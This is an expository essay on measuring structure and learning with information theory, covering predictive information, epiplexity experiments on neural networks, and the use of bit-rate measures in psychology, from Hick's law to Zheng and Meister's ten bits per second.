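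Any part of the entropy that grows in proportion to length cancels out of the formula. The remainder depends on how much there is to learn. Bialek and colleagues illustrate this with three simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down like a binary digit. In the first chain, neighbouring spins always influenced one another with the same strength. In the second, that strength changed every 400,000 spins. In the third, a set of influences over longer distances changed as well. The entropy of a stretch grew nearly linearly with its length in all three. Once the linear part was subtracted, the remainder was constant in the first chain, grew as the logarithm of the length in the second, and grew faster, as a power of the length, in the third.

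Logarithmic growth is typical when learning a rule with a fixed number of unknown quantities. With k unknowns, the predictive information after N symbols is about (k/2) log₂ N bits. For a coin of unknown bias, that is about 5 bits after a thousand tosses and about 10 after a million. The first figure matches the number of extra bits needed in the earlier example because the bias was unknown. Almost everything the observer has seen is therefore useless for prediction. The code length of English falls slowly as the context grows, and adding up its excess over the final level gives the predictive information. Bialek and colleagues saw hints that language belongs with the third chain.

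They also argue that their measure is unique. They start with Shannon's conditions, which lead to entropy, and add two more. First, the measure should not change when someone records a continuous signal in different units. This removes the part of the entropy that grows in proportion to length. Second, the measure should not change under local alterations, such as spelling errors that a reader can correct from the neighbouring letters. This removes any part that stays finite, leaving only the part that grows without limit but not in proportion to length.

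By that standard, all three of the million-digit strings come from sources with no complexity, and so does any source with a finite memory, however intricate. But if the finite part is kept, a block of random digits repeated forever has as much predictive information as the block has digits, although the source is only copying. Bennett makes a similar objection to measuring organisation by the information that distant parts of an object share, because smashing a piece of glass quickly creates a great deal of it in the matching surfaces of the fragments.

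### Separating the rule from the accidents

Entropy counts every unpredictable symbol alike, so a measure of structure must separate the rule behind a sequence from its random details. Effective complexity treats the rule as the simplest good theory of the sequence, while predictive information treats it as whatever keeps helping with prediction. Neither measure ranks π clearly above the other two strings, because its rule is short and a receiver who knows it has nothing left to learn. Only logical depth might rank it higher, because it measures the computation needed to apply a rule instead of the rule's length. A short rule that takes a lot of computation to apply and a rule that takes many observations to learn are both reasonable examples of structure, and one number is unlikely to rank them correctly.

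Every candidate measure depends on arbitrary choices. The choice of computer is the least troublesome, because it changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. The significance level in logical depth and the tolerance in effective complexity can determine whether a string counts as structured. The uniqueness argument for predictive information fixes the formula only for someone who agrees about which changes to a signal are unimportant. Bialek and colleagues concede that readers who expect different subjects may disagree about how rich a newspaper article is.

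## Learning by reasoning and computation

The digits of π carry no Shannon information for a receiver who can compute them, but the receiver still learns something by computing them. Most learning in mathematics is of this kind. A theorem follows from its axioms, so anyone who is certain of the axioms should give it a probability of 1, which makes its surprisal zero, even though people learn new things by reading proofs.

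One could calculate information from a real reader's probabilities instead of an ideal reader's. A mathematician who thinks a conjecture is as likely to be true as false would then get one bit from its proof. But if the conjecture follows from axioms the mathematician already accepts, its probability should have been 1 from the start. Shannon's theory has no rule for how an hour of calculation, with no new message, should move a probability from 1/2 to 1.

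### The scandal of deduction

The same difficulty affects Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, in which a sentence is informative if it rules out possible states of the world. A valid conclusion rules out no state that its premises left open. In 1973 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" and asked what use logic and mathematics would be if deduction gave us no new information.

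D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, review older answers to the question of how deduction can teach us anything. Carl Hempel held that a theorem is new only psychologically, because we had not noticed that our assumptions contained it. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could see by inspection that one sentence follows from others. A truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic sentences, is such a notation for propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". But an argument with 100 basic sentences needs a table of 2¹⁰⁰ rows, which would take about 40 trillion years to fill in at a billion rows a second.

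Quicker methods settle many arguments in propositional logic, but logicians conjecture that no method settles all of them in a time that grows only as a power of their length. For first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", they have proved that no mechanical procedure can settle every case. Hintikka concluded that Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, which he called depth information, can't be the only one, because in general it can't be calculated. He added surface information, which can always be calculated. Deduction increases it when a step in a proof introduces an individual that the premises did not mention, much as a proof in geometry may need a line added to the original figure.

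D'Agostino and Floridi object that Hintikka's measure counts too few deductions as informative. In propositional logic, surface and depth information are equal, so by this measure we learn no more from the argument with 100 basic sentences than from "it is cold and wet, so it is wet".

D'Agostino and Floridi look at the temporary assumptions a reasoner has to make during a deduction. If either Ann or Ben has the key, and Ann does not, it follows directly that Ben has it. A second deduction starts from the premises that either Ann or Ben has the key, that if Ann has it, she locked the door, and that if Ben has it, he locked the door. To conclude that the door is locked, one has to assume that Ann has the key, then assume that Ben does, and see that the door is locked in both cases. Neither assumption is among the premises. They call such assumptions virtual information, and count a deduction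 as uninformative only if it does not require them.

A program can check any deduction that needs no virtual information in time that grows at most as the square of its length. Allowing suppositions within suppositions, up to a fixed depth, gives a series of stronger logics that together cover all of propositional logic. Each is manageable, but checking takes more computation as the depth increases. Similarly, some Sudoku puzzles can be solved by elimination, while others force the player to try a digit and follow its consequences.

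Measuring a deduction's informativeness by the suppositions it needs explains why some deductions are harder to see than others, without assuming that anyone is careless. But this measure does not show how much a person learns. A chain of a thousand steps of the form "if A then B" needs no suppositions, so it counts as uninformative however long it takes to follow.

### The data processing inequality

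Calculating with a message raises the same question as deducing from premises. Let X be the source, M the message, and Y whatever the receiver works out from M. The data processing inequality is the theorem that

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;M),

so no calculation on a message can add information about its source. To prove it, write I(X;Y|M) for what Y adds about X for someone who already has M, and split the information that M and Y together give about X in two ways:

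I(X;M) + I(X;Y|M) = I(X;Y) + I(X;M|Y).

The second term on the left is zero because Y comes from M alone, and the last term on the right is never negative, so the inequality follows. In Hamming's code, for example, correcting the wrong digit makes a block readable, but the corrected block contains no more information about what was sent than the seven received digits did.

Suppose a sender scrambles a 1,000-character letter using a published method and a secret key of 56 random binary digits. English carries about one bit per character, so roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ letters of this length make sense, out of 2⁴⁷⁶⁰ possible strings drawn from 27 symbols. Unscrambling with a wrong key gives what is in effect a random string, so the chance that any of the wrong keys produces readable English is about 2⁻³⁷⁰⁴. Only one letter fits the scrambled text, so the mutual information between them is the full 1,000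 bits, and finding the key adds no Shannon information.

A receiver who tests a billion keys a second might need more than two years to read the letter. With a key of 128 digits it could take 10²² years. The mutual information is 1,000 bits in both cases, and it would be the same if the sender had not scrambled the letter.

### Usable information

In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues replaced the ideal receiver with one who can use only a certain set of predictors, V. For each predictor f in the set, calculate its average surprisal when it has to predict Y from X. The lowest average is

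H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of log₂ [1/f(Y given X)].

If H_V(Y) is the lowest average for predictors that do not see X, then the usable information that X provides about Y is

H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

When V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. But if V contains only predictors that finish within a day, and the sender scrambles each letter with a new 128-digit key, then well-scrambled text has practically no usable information about the letter. Once the text is unscrambled, all the information about the letter is usable. Processing can therefore increase usable information, which cannot happen with mutual information because of the data processing inequality.

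Finzi and colleagues point out that the limit applies to using a predictor, not to finding one. If the sender always used the same key, V would include a fast program with that key built in. The scrambled text would then count as fully usable, even if nobody knew which program to run.

### Epiplexity

In January 2026 Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure they call epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. They began with three statements that hold for receivers with unlimited computing power but seem to conflict with experience:

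1. Deterministic processing can't add information. But AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human from the rules alone, by playing against itself.
2. The information in a set of data does not depend on the order in which it arrives. But language models predict English better from left to right than backwards.
3. A model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced the data. But people who watch a simple process often discover patterns that nobody put into it.

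The definition starts, like effective complexity, from a description in two parts: a program that gives probabilities, and the data encoded with those probabilities. For a random source of data X and a time limit T, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + average of log₂ [1/P(X)]

among the programs that run within T steps, where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, and its time-bounded entropy is the remaining term, the average surprisal of X under P*. Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure that a receiver with limited time can extract, and time-bounded entropy to capture whatever still looks random to that receiver.

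Fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program gives every string the same probability. An alternating sequence has little entropy or epiplexity. Effective complexity needs an arbitrary tolerance to separate rule from accident. Epiplexity instead needs a time limit, which is at least a constraint that real learners face. But, as with usable information, the formal definition limits only the time a program takes to run, not the time spent finding it.

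### Pseudorandomness

The clearest case for limiting the receiver's computing power comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin tosses. A program or test is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than a power of the length. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on them.

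Suppose a generator stretches a seed of 256 random bits into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits, and a Kolmogorov complexity of at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. To a receiver without the seed, it looks like a million coin tosses.

Finzi and colleagues prove that time-bounded entropy matches how the output looks to this receiver. The output's entropy is nearly its full length, and its epiplexity is close to a constant. The proof uses the fact that a string of coin tosses very rarely has a code much shorter than itself. If some fast model regularly gave the generator's output much shorter codes, code length would be a fast test for telling the output from coin tosses, and by definition no such test exists.

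A deterministic program has thus turned 256 bits of time-bounded entropy into nearly a million. It has added randomness, however, and a learner wants structure. The theory is much weaker on structure. Assuming that basic cryptographic functions exist, the researchers prove only that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. They rely on measurements for anything larger.

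### Measuring structure from a training run

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks, whose training adjusts millions of internal numbers to predict data better. Counting the bits needed to store all those numbers would overstate how much a network has learned, so they instead estimate how many bits it takes to reproduce the training.

The simpler method records the network's surprisal on each piece of data just before it trains on that piece. Training lowers the surprisal until it levels off. The estimate of epiplexity is the total surprisal above that final level. For a coin of unknown bias, this total is the roughly five extra bits a learner needs over a thousand tosses.

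This method is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper limit from another, and the difference need not be a limit on anything. The second method trains a "student" network on text that a "teacher" network generates. At each step, a code has to convey only how the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's, which takes about as many bits as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. The sum of these bits is the length of an actual code for the student, with a known running time. The second method is two to ten times slower than the first. The first method's estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods rank similar kinds of data in much the same way.

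For each computation budget, the researchers vary the network's size and training length and keep the combination with the shortest two-part description. They count training toward the budget, although the formal definition does not require this.

### Structure from simple rules

One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row. Under every rule, the starting row determines the later row, so the Shannon entropy of the later row given the starting row is zero.

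| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Near the maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex, with recurring shapes | Medium | High |

Networks learned rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly as they got more computation.

These figures describe the networks more than the rules. A conventional program could compute the answer for any of the rules with 48 × 64 = 3,072 lookups in a table of eight entries. Rule 30 looked random because the networks had to produce the final row directly, without working out the rows in between.

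In a later test on rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let some networks write out intermediate rows. When computation was limited, the networks that answered directly did better, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more of the recurring shapes and how these collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly overtook them, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably found the simple rule and now had enough computation to apply it repeatedly.

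The researchers did not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity, so the example supports the argument only by analogy. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, given an enormous amount of time. AlphaZero plays well in a reasonable time using a network of tens of millions of adjustable numbers, produced by thousands of hours of computation. The comparison shows why a player with limited time needs a longer program than one with unlimited time, but not how many bits AlphaZero learned, since a network can have far more adjustable numbers than it needs.

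### Reading backwards

The entropy per letter of a text is the same whether its letters are predicted forward or backward. Each of Shannon's approximations to it, F(N), equals the entropy of a block of N letters minus that of a block of N − 1, and a block has the same probability whichever end one starts from. In 1951 Shannon tested whether guessing is also equally easy in both directions by having a subject guess each letter from the ones that come after it. On samples of 101 letters, the subject's first guess was right 70 times going forward and 66 times going backward. The subject needed more than eight guesses for four letters going forward and for nine going backward.

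Shannon called the backward task "subjectively much more difficult", although the scores were only slightly worse. With one subject and two short samples, a difference of four correct guesses could easily be chance. The test suggests that a person can get nearly the same information from a text in either direction, but with very different amounts of effort. Neither entropy nor the number of correct guesses measures that effort.

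For a receiver with limited time, the order of a message's parts can also change how much there is to learn from it. Multiplying 83 by 97 takes less time than finding the two factors of 8,051, and with known methods the gap widens quickly for larger numbers. A list that gives two primes and then their product is therefore easier to predict than one that gives the product first. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, the total time-bounded entropy depends on whether the input or the output comes first.

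They tested this with records of chess games. They trained one set of networks on the moves of each game followed by the final position, and another on the final position followed by the moves. Working out the position from the moves is routine, but guessing the moves from the position is harder. The two orders gave similar results with small compute budgets. With larger ones, putting the position first led to higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity.

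The researchers then gave networks of both kinds 50,000 further examples of two new tasks. Both kinds did equally well at chess puzzles, but the networks that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. These networks had learned something from the harder data that carried over to only one of the two tasks.

### Learning more than the source contains

Predicting a text can take skills that producing it does not. In 2019, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the example of a murder mystery to explain what predicting text can require. The writer can choose the murderer first and invent clues to match, but a reader who wants to predict the name on the last page has to work back from the clues. A predictor that uses the true probabilities has the lowest possible average surprisal, but calculating those probabilities can require these additional skills.

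Finzi and colleagues built a simple version in which a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The network saw only part of the table, so to predict well it had to read that part and estimate the rest from the sequence itself. The trained networks came close to the best possible score, and epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was. The generating program never estimates anything, so the networks had learned a method that the program does not contain.

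### Text, chess and images

The researchers also compared natural data, using networks with up to 160 million adjustable numbers. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess records and then small pictures. Over 99% of the information in the pictures was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each point.

For larger collections, they derived a formula from published measurements of how prediction improves with more data. By that formula, with unlimited computing power, the epiplexity of a trillion tokens of text would be about 90 billion bits, or 3% of the total information. A trillion tokens of very small images would have an epiplexity of about 1.3 billion bits. But the formula gives a higher figure the more slowly prediction improves, so it can't distinguish data with a lot of structure from data that these networks learn inefficiently.

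Some evidence suggests that epiplexity tracks something useful. An earlier method for training language models favoured whichever kinds of text the model was currently improving on fastest. Finzi and colleagues found that this method raised epiplexity, and models trained with it had done better on later tasks. They stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner takes in, not whether that structure will help with any particular task.

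### Creating information or gaining access to it

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, describe the effect of computation without saying that it creates information. In their example, a receiver has a row of n positions, one of which holds a 1. The row contains log₂ n bits about where the 1 is. After inspecting b positions, the receiver has on average

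log₂ n − [(n − b)/n] log₂ (n − b)

bits. With 1,024 positions, the amount is zero at the start, 5.5 bits after half the positions, and 10 bits at the end. The row has not changed, and the receiver has only gained access to what it contained. Zenil and colleagues define accessible information as the most that any procedure within a given budget can extract about a specified question. It can never fall as the budget grows, and it can never exceed the mutual information.

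They also distinguish computing from observing. Two years of work on the scrambled letter can reveal what the sender wrote, but no amount of work can reveal whether the sender has since changed their mind. They think chess programs that play against themselves learn by computing, because the rules and the result of each game provide a standard that the program did not invent.

Much of the disagreement is about words. Finzi and colleagues accept the data processing inequality, and Zenil and colleagues accept that computation can make a fixed message far more useful. When Finzi and colleagues speak of creating information, they mean increasing a quantity defined for a limited receiver. Zenil and colleagues would call a similar increase better access. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses "epiplexity" for two quantities: the mutual information between a learner's internal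 state and the structure of its environment, and the length of the program in a time-limited description. The data processing inequality applies to the first, and the claims about creating information concern the second.

Accessible information measures how well a receiver can answer a question, while epiplexity measures the length of the best program the receiver has enough computing power to run. In the test on rule 54, epiplexity fell when the networks apparently found the simple rule, even though they could then describe the data more briefly. By this measure, a student who learns one general law that replaces a page of special cases ends up with less knowledge.

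## Measuring people as communication channels

Finzi and colleagues used a record of a network's training to estimate how much structure it had learned. Nobody has such a record for a person. In the early 1950s, psychologists tried treating the person as a communication channel, which does not require one. An experimenter picks signals at random, records the responses, and calculates how much information gets through and how long each bit takes.

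### Choosing and moving

In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick timed people as they pressed a key to match whichever of several small lamps had just lit up. With two to ten equally likely lamps, the average reaction time rose with the logarithm of their number, n:

reaction time = K log₂(n + 1).

Hick added the 1 because the person is also unsure whether any lamp is about to light. Julius Merkel had found a similar rise in reaction time in 1885, long before anyone measured information in bits.

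In a second experiment, Hick had people hurry through the ten-lamp task and accept some mistakes. Someone who always presses the right key transmits 3.32 bits per lamp. Someone who gets a fifth of the responses wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine keys, transmits 1.97 bits. Hick found that people lost information roughly in proportion to the time they saved, so the rate stayed at about five bits per second. At that rate, an accurate response would take 0.66 seconds and a hasty one 0.39. He considered several mechanisms that might produce a constant rate, but he could not tell from his data which was right.

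In Hick's first experiment, entropy rose only because the number of lamps did, so people might have been sensitive to the number alone. Ray Hyman separated the two in 1953. His participants called out the name of whichever light came on, and he changed the entropy by using more lights, by making some lights more frequent than others, or by making each light depend on the one before. With four lights, equal frequencies give 2 bits, frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 give 1.75, and a rule that no light comes on twice in a row gives 1.58. Average reaction time followed nearly the same straight line in all three cases:

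reaction time = a + bH.

Here a is the time a person needs to see a light and respond when there is no choice to make, and b is the extra time per bit. If response time depended only on the number of lights, people would not have been faster when some lights were more frequent than others.

Paul Fitts applied the idea to movement in 1954. In one of his tasks, people tapped a stylus back and forth between two targets as fast as they could. Fitts defined the difficulty of each movement as log₂(2A/W) bits, where A is the distance between the targets and W is the width of each target. Targets half an inch wide and eight inches apart have a difficulty of 5 bits, and so do targets an inch wide and sixteen inches apart. The time per movement increased linearly with difficulty, and in all four of Fitts's tasks practised people reached 10 to 12 bits per second at their best.

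Fitts reasoned by analogy with a noisy channel, treating the distance as the signal and the width of the target as the noise. But the person tapping knows exactly where the next target is, so Fitts's bits measure how precisely the hand has to land rather than uncertainty about the message.

Both laws are still in use. *Interactive Inference* (2025) describes how designers of computer interfaces multiply the bits in a task by a measured time per bit to predict how long a user will take. Engineers also use Fitts's unit to compare pointing devices. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people averaged 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with a mouse, depending on the task, and 0.3 to 0.5 with a brain-computer interface. The comparison works whether or not the bits are information in Shannon's sense, because the targets are the same for both devices.

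### Judgement and memory

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews experiments on absolute judgement, in which a person perceives one item and has to say which member of a known set it is. In experiments by Irwin Pollack, listeners almost never confused two or three pitches but made many mistakes with fourteen. The mutual information between the tone and the answer rose with the number of tones until it levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six tones perfectly. The limits for other judgements were similar, at 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of water and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line. People transmitted more information when items differed in several ways at once, reaching about 7 bits for sounds that varied in six respects.

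*Statistical Information and Uncertainty* (Laming, 2010) includes a table of answers from an experiment of this kind, with ten sound levels two decibels apart. Of the 1,720 answers, 52% were right and another 41% were off by one level. The mutual information calculated from the table is 1.65 bits, about half of what a listener would need to identify all ten levels. This is below Miller's figure for loudness, probably because the sounds covered only 18 decibels.

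Miller found that the number of bits people can remember from a list they have just heard is not fixed, although one would expect it to be if people are channels with a fixed capacity.

| Material | Bits per item | Items recalled | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 1 | About 9 | 9 |
| Decimal digits | 3.3 | About 7 | 23 |
| Words from a list of 1,000 | 10 | About 5 | 50 |

A memory with room for 23 bits would hold only two or three of the words. Miller concluded that memory span is roughly constant in chunks, his term for units a person already knows as wholes, and almost independent of how many bits each chunk contains.

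People can usually repeat about nine binary digits, yet they can remember about 50 bits of words. This is awkward for the channel picture because a channel's capacity in bits does not depend on what the symbols stand for. A memory that can hold 50 bits of words ought to hold 50 binary digits as well, if the person codes them efficiently. With practice, people come close. They can learn to hear each group of three binary digits as a single digit from 0 to 7, so that 101 becomes 5, and remember the new digits instead. The psychologist Sidney Smith used this sort of recoding to teach himself to repeat 40 binary digits without a mistake. The usual span of nine therefore depends on the code a person uses, and nobody can work out how many bits someone will remember without knowing what that person has already learned.

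Miller called recoding a very important process that deserved much more attention. He also suspected it was a coincidence that people can tell apart about seven categories and remember about seven items, since judgement is limited by the number of bits and memory by the number of chunks.

### Second thoughts

Psychologists were already arguing about whether to use the theory. In 1955 Lee Cronbach criticised the indiscriminate use of information measures in psychology. Sayood thinks that Cronbach may have misunderstood parts of the theory, but that much of his caution was justified. In 1956 Shannon warned in a short editorial, "The Bandwagon", that the theory's importance had perhaps grown beyond its real accomplishments. He called its hard core "a branch of mathematics, a strictly deductive system". Only experiments, not theorems, can establish whether a person behaves like an ideal decoder.

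Further experiments showed that the time per bit is not a constant of the human mind. In 1959 J. A. Leonard had people press whichever key vibrated under their finger, and their reaction times hardly changed between two keys and eight, although the entropy rose from 1 bit to 3. In Hick's and Hyman's tasks, uncertainty about the signal and uncertainty about the response rise together. Later experimenters varied them separately, using visual signals and spoken answers, and found that uncertainty about the response accounted for most of the effect. Reaction time does rise in a straight line with entropy, but the slope depends on how naturally the responses fit the signals and on how much practice people have had.

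Laming makes a more basic objection. Deriving Hick's law from Shannon's theory requires assuming that the person works at or near channel capacity. Shannon's codes approach capacity by combining many symbols into long blocks, which requires storing the symbols and accepting a delay. A participant in Hick's experiment has to answer each lamp before the next one lights. People are also bad at storing a stream of signals while they respond to it. Laming reproduces results from a 1958 experiment by Wayne Kirchner, in which people responded either to the current signal or to an earlier one. Sailors were right every time with the current signal, 86% of the time with the signal two places back, and 55% with the signal three places back.

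The code words for the four-letter source average 1.75 digits without any long blocks, so a person who identified a lamp by a series of yes-or-no decisions would also take a time proportional to the entropy. But this is a theory about a particular mental process, and it has to explain why Leonard's participants did not need the extra decisions. Laming's 1968 book was the most thorough attempt to explain reaction times with information theory, and he wrote in 2001 that unpublished results had shown the idea to be hopeless.

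He still sees a use for the theory. Mutual information measures how well the data distinguish the hypothesis that responses depend on the stimuli from the hypothesis that they don't. An experimenter with no model of the brain can use it to find where information is lost between stimulus and response, but it doesn't explain how people choose.

In 2003 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce gave a different reason for the theory's decline in psychology. The symbols in Shannon's theory have no internal structure, so an engineer can swap any two of them, like the entries in the shipping company's code book, without changing any quantity. Psychological stimuli are not interchangeable. In Laming's table, listeners who misidentified a sound nearly always mistook it for a neighbouring one. If the labels on the ten responses were shuffled, so that a listener who heard the quietest sound usually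 answered with the name of the loudest, the mutual information would still be 1.65 bits.

Structure also matters from one trial to the next. Luce and his colleagues had found that a listener's answer depends on the previous sound and answer, strongly if the current and previous sounds are similar in loudness and hardly at all if they are far apart. Luce made an exception for cases with only two possible stimuli, where there is little structure to ignore and probability models of detection work well.

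### Giving errors a cost

Shannon had made some provision for errors of unequal importance in the last part of his 1948 paper, and this became rate-distortion theory. One assigns a cost d(x, y) to answering y when the truth is x, and asks for the smallest mutual information that keeps the average cost below a given level. The best possible channel then has the form

p(y given x) ∝ p(y) e^(−s d(x, y)),

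where s is a number that sets how heavily costs count. Costly confusions become rare and cheap ones stay common.

The theory explains an otherwise odd finding in Miller's paper. Pollack widened the range of pitches about twentyfold, and the information transmitted changed by only a small percentage. Suppose a quantity is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and errors are measured by their squares. With R bits per judgement, the smallest possible root-mean-square error is σ × 2⁻ᴿ, which is about 0.18σ for 2.5 bits. If the number of bits per judgement stays fixed, a listener's errors will therefore grow in proportion to the range, however easy it is to tell neighbouring tones apart when they are played side by side.

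Chris Sims applied the theory to human perception and memory in 2016. Two years later he used it to derive Roger Shepard's universal law of generalisation, which states that the tendency to treat one stimulus like another falls exponentially with the distance between them. Xie and Alanwar (2026) count both among the theory's successes in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a review that compares human and machine use of language.

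This is a good answer to Luce, but it represents the structure of the stimuli through the penalty for each error, and information theory does not supply that penalty. The listeners in Laming's table missed by one step 702 times, by two steps 112 times and by three steps 8 times. If the penalty were proportional to distance, each further step would cut the number of confusions by about the same factor. The second step cuts it by a factor of about 6 and the third by about 14, so the penalty must rise faster than the distance, perhaps as its square. A researcher who can choose the penalty after seeing the data can fit many patterns. A stricter test would set it beforehand, for instance by paying participants less for larger errors.

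Alexandre Zénon and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the effort of a mental task depends on how much information a person needs to update their prior knowledge enough to do it. This would explain why unfamiliar tasks are tiring and why performance improves with practice. It might also explain the results of J. R. Stroop's experiment, which Xie and Alanwar describe. People took 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares, but 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 words that named other colours. Hick's law cannot explain the difference, because the entropy of the answer is the same in both lists. But suppose habit gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 for a square and 1/16 for a misleading word. Giving the right answer then requires a belief change of 1 bit for the square and 4 bits for the word. These probabilities are invented, and a real test would need an independent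 way to measure them, just as surprisal theory needs one for readers' expectations.

In 2023 Thomas Christie and colleagues revisited the reaction-time laws with a model of neural decoding. Simulated nerve cells fire at random, at rates that depend on the signal. An ideal decoder starts with a prior, updates it as the spikes arrive, and responds when its remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold. More alternatives mean more uncertainty to remove, so the response takes longer. The model reproduced the Hick-Hyman law, the trade-off between speed and accuracy, and the gradual improvement in speed with practice. It also avoids Laming's objection about blocks, since the decoder reads a continuous signal and can stop at any moment. Christie and colleagues described it as a toy model. It shows that something like Hick's original idea could work, but race models, in which separate counters accumulate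 evidence for each alternative, can produce the same logarithmic relationship without measuring anything in bits.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. They ran no new experiments. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Zheng doubted the figure at first and checked it against examples from the past century.

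Their simplest example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. That is 2 words a second, and at 5 letters per word and about 1 bit per letter it comes to

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

Meister explained the typist's rate differently in an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine. He said a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10 bits. This rate assumes one bit per letter, which is Shannon's estimate for English. Shannon's bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter would put it between 6 and 13 bits per second.

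To rule out the fingers as the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perceiving from acting. One such task is blindfold cubing, in which the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so learning which one it is takes 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking.

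In competitive card memory, contestants study a shuffled deck and recall its order after a delay. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record holder studied one for 12.74 seconds, taking in about 18 bits per second. Recall began five minutes after the deck appeared, so the cards had to stay in memory much longer than the cube did, but the rate was no lower.

| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
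|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a key for a lamp (Hick) | Up to about 3 bits | Under a second | About 5 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 letters | 1 second | 10 |
| Studying a cube | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 letters | 1 second | 28 to 45 |

The figures differ by a factor of nine, and some of the higher ones are probably overestimates. The reading rate assumes that the eye takes in seven to nine new letters at each fixation, whereas an ordinary pace of about 240 words a minute is only 20 letters a second. Zheng and Meister also list speech at 39 bits per second, but point out that this ignores much of the redundancy of language. They think many of the numbers are reliable only to within a factor of two, which hardly matters for their comparison.

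Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the eye's six million cones could transmit about 1.6 billion. Behaviour would then use roughly one bit in every hundred million. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate, based on recordings from guinea pigs, of about ten million bits per second for everything the eye sends to the brain. Behaviour would then use about one bit in a million. The gap is enormous on either estimate, and Zheng and Meister say that nobody has a convincing explanation for it. They find it especially puzzling that people can follow only one train of thought at a time when the brain has billions of neurons.

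### Which differences count

Zheng and Meister write the rate as a mutual information,

I = H(A) − H(A|C),

where A is what the person does in the next second and C is the context, including the task. H(A) is as large as one likes, because it grows with the precision of the measurement. An observer who records a finger's position to a thousandth of a millimetre will distinguish many more actions than one who records it to the nearest centimetre. So they count only the differences that matter to the task. Pressing a different key changes the text. Pressing the same key after 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not, and counts as noise.

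It is sensible to count only the variation that matters to the task, but the measured rate then changes with the task even if the movements stay the same. If a pianist strikes ten notes a second, as a typist might strike ten keys, and a listener cares when each note falls to within a tenth of the available interval, the timing adds up to log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, per note. That is up to 33 bits per second on top of the choice of notes, and loudness would add more. Zheng and Meister leave out dancing because it has no criterion of correctness for separating signal from noise.

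"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" estimates the information rate of an artist who paints whole cities from memory after a helicopter ride. It assumes that he correctly drew 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after a 45-minute flight. That gives about 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second. The result depends on how many styles are allowed and on leaving out everything else in the picture.

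The comparison with the senses counts every distinguishable change in the light reaching the eye, whether or not it relates to the manuscript, but counts only the letters the typist produces. Counting only letters at both ends would give 10 bits per second in and 10 out, while counting every distinguishable movement would make the output far higher. Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in the question, roughly estimates that it takes 465 bits per second to describe fourteen groups of joints, each in one of ten positions and measured ten times a second. This estimate is too high in treating all the positions as equally likely and independent, but too low in ignoring the fingers.

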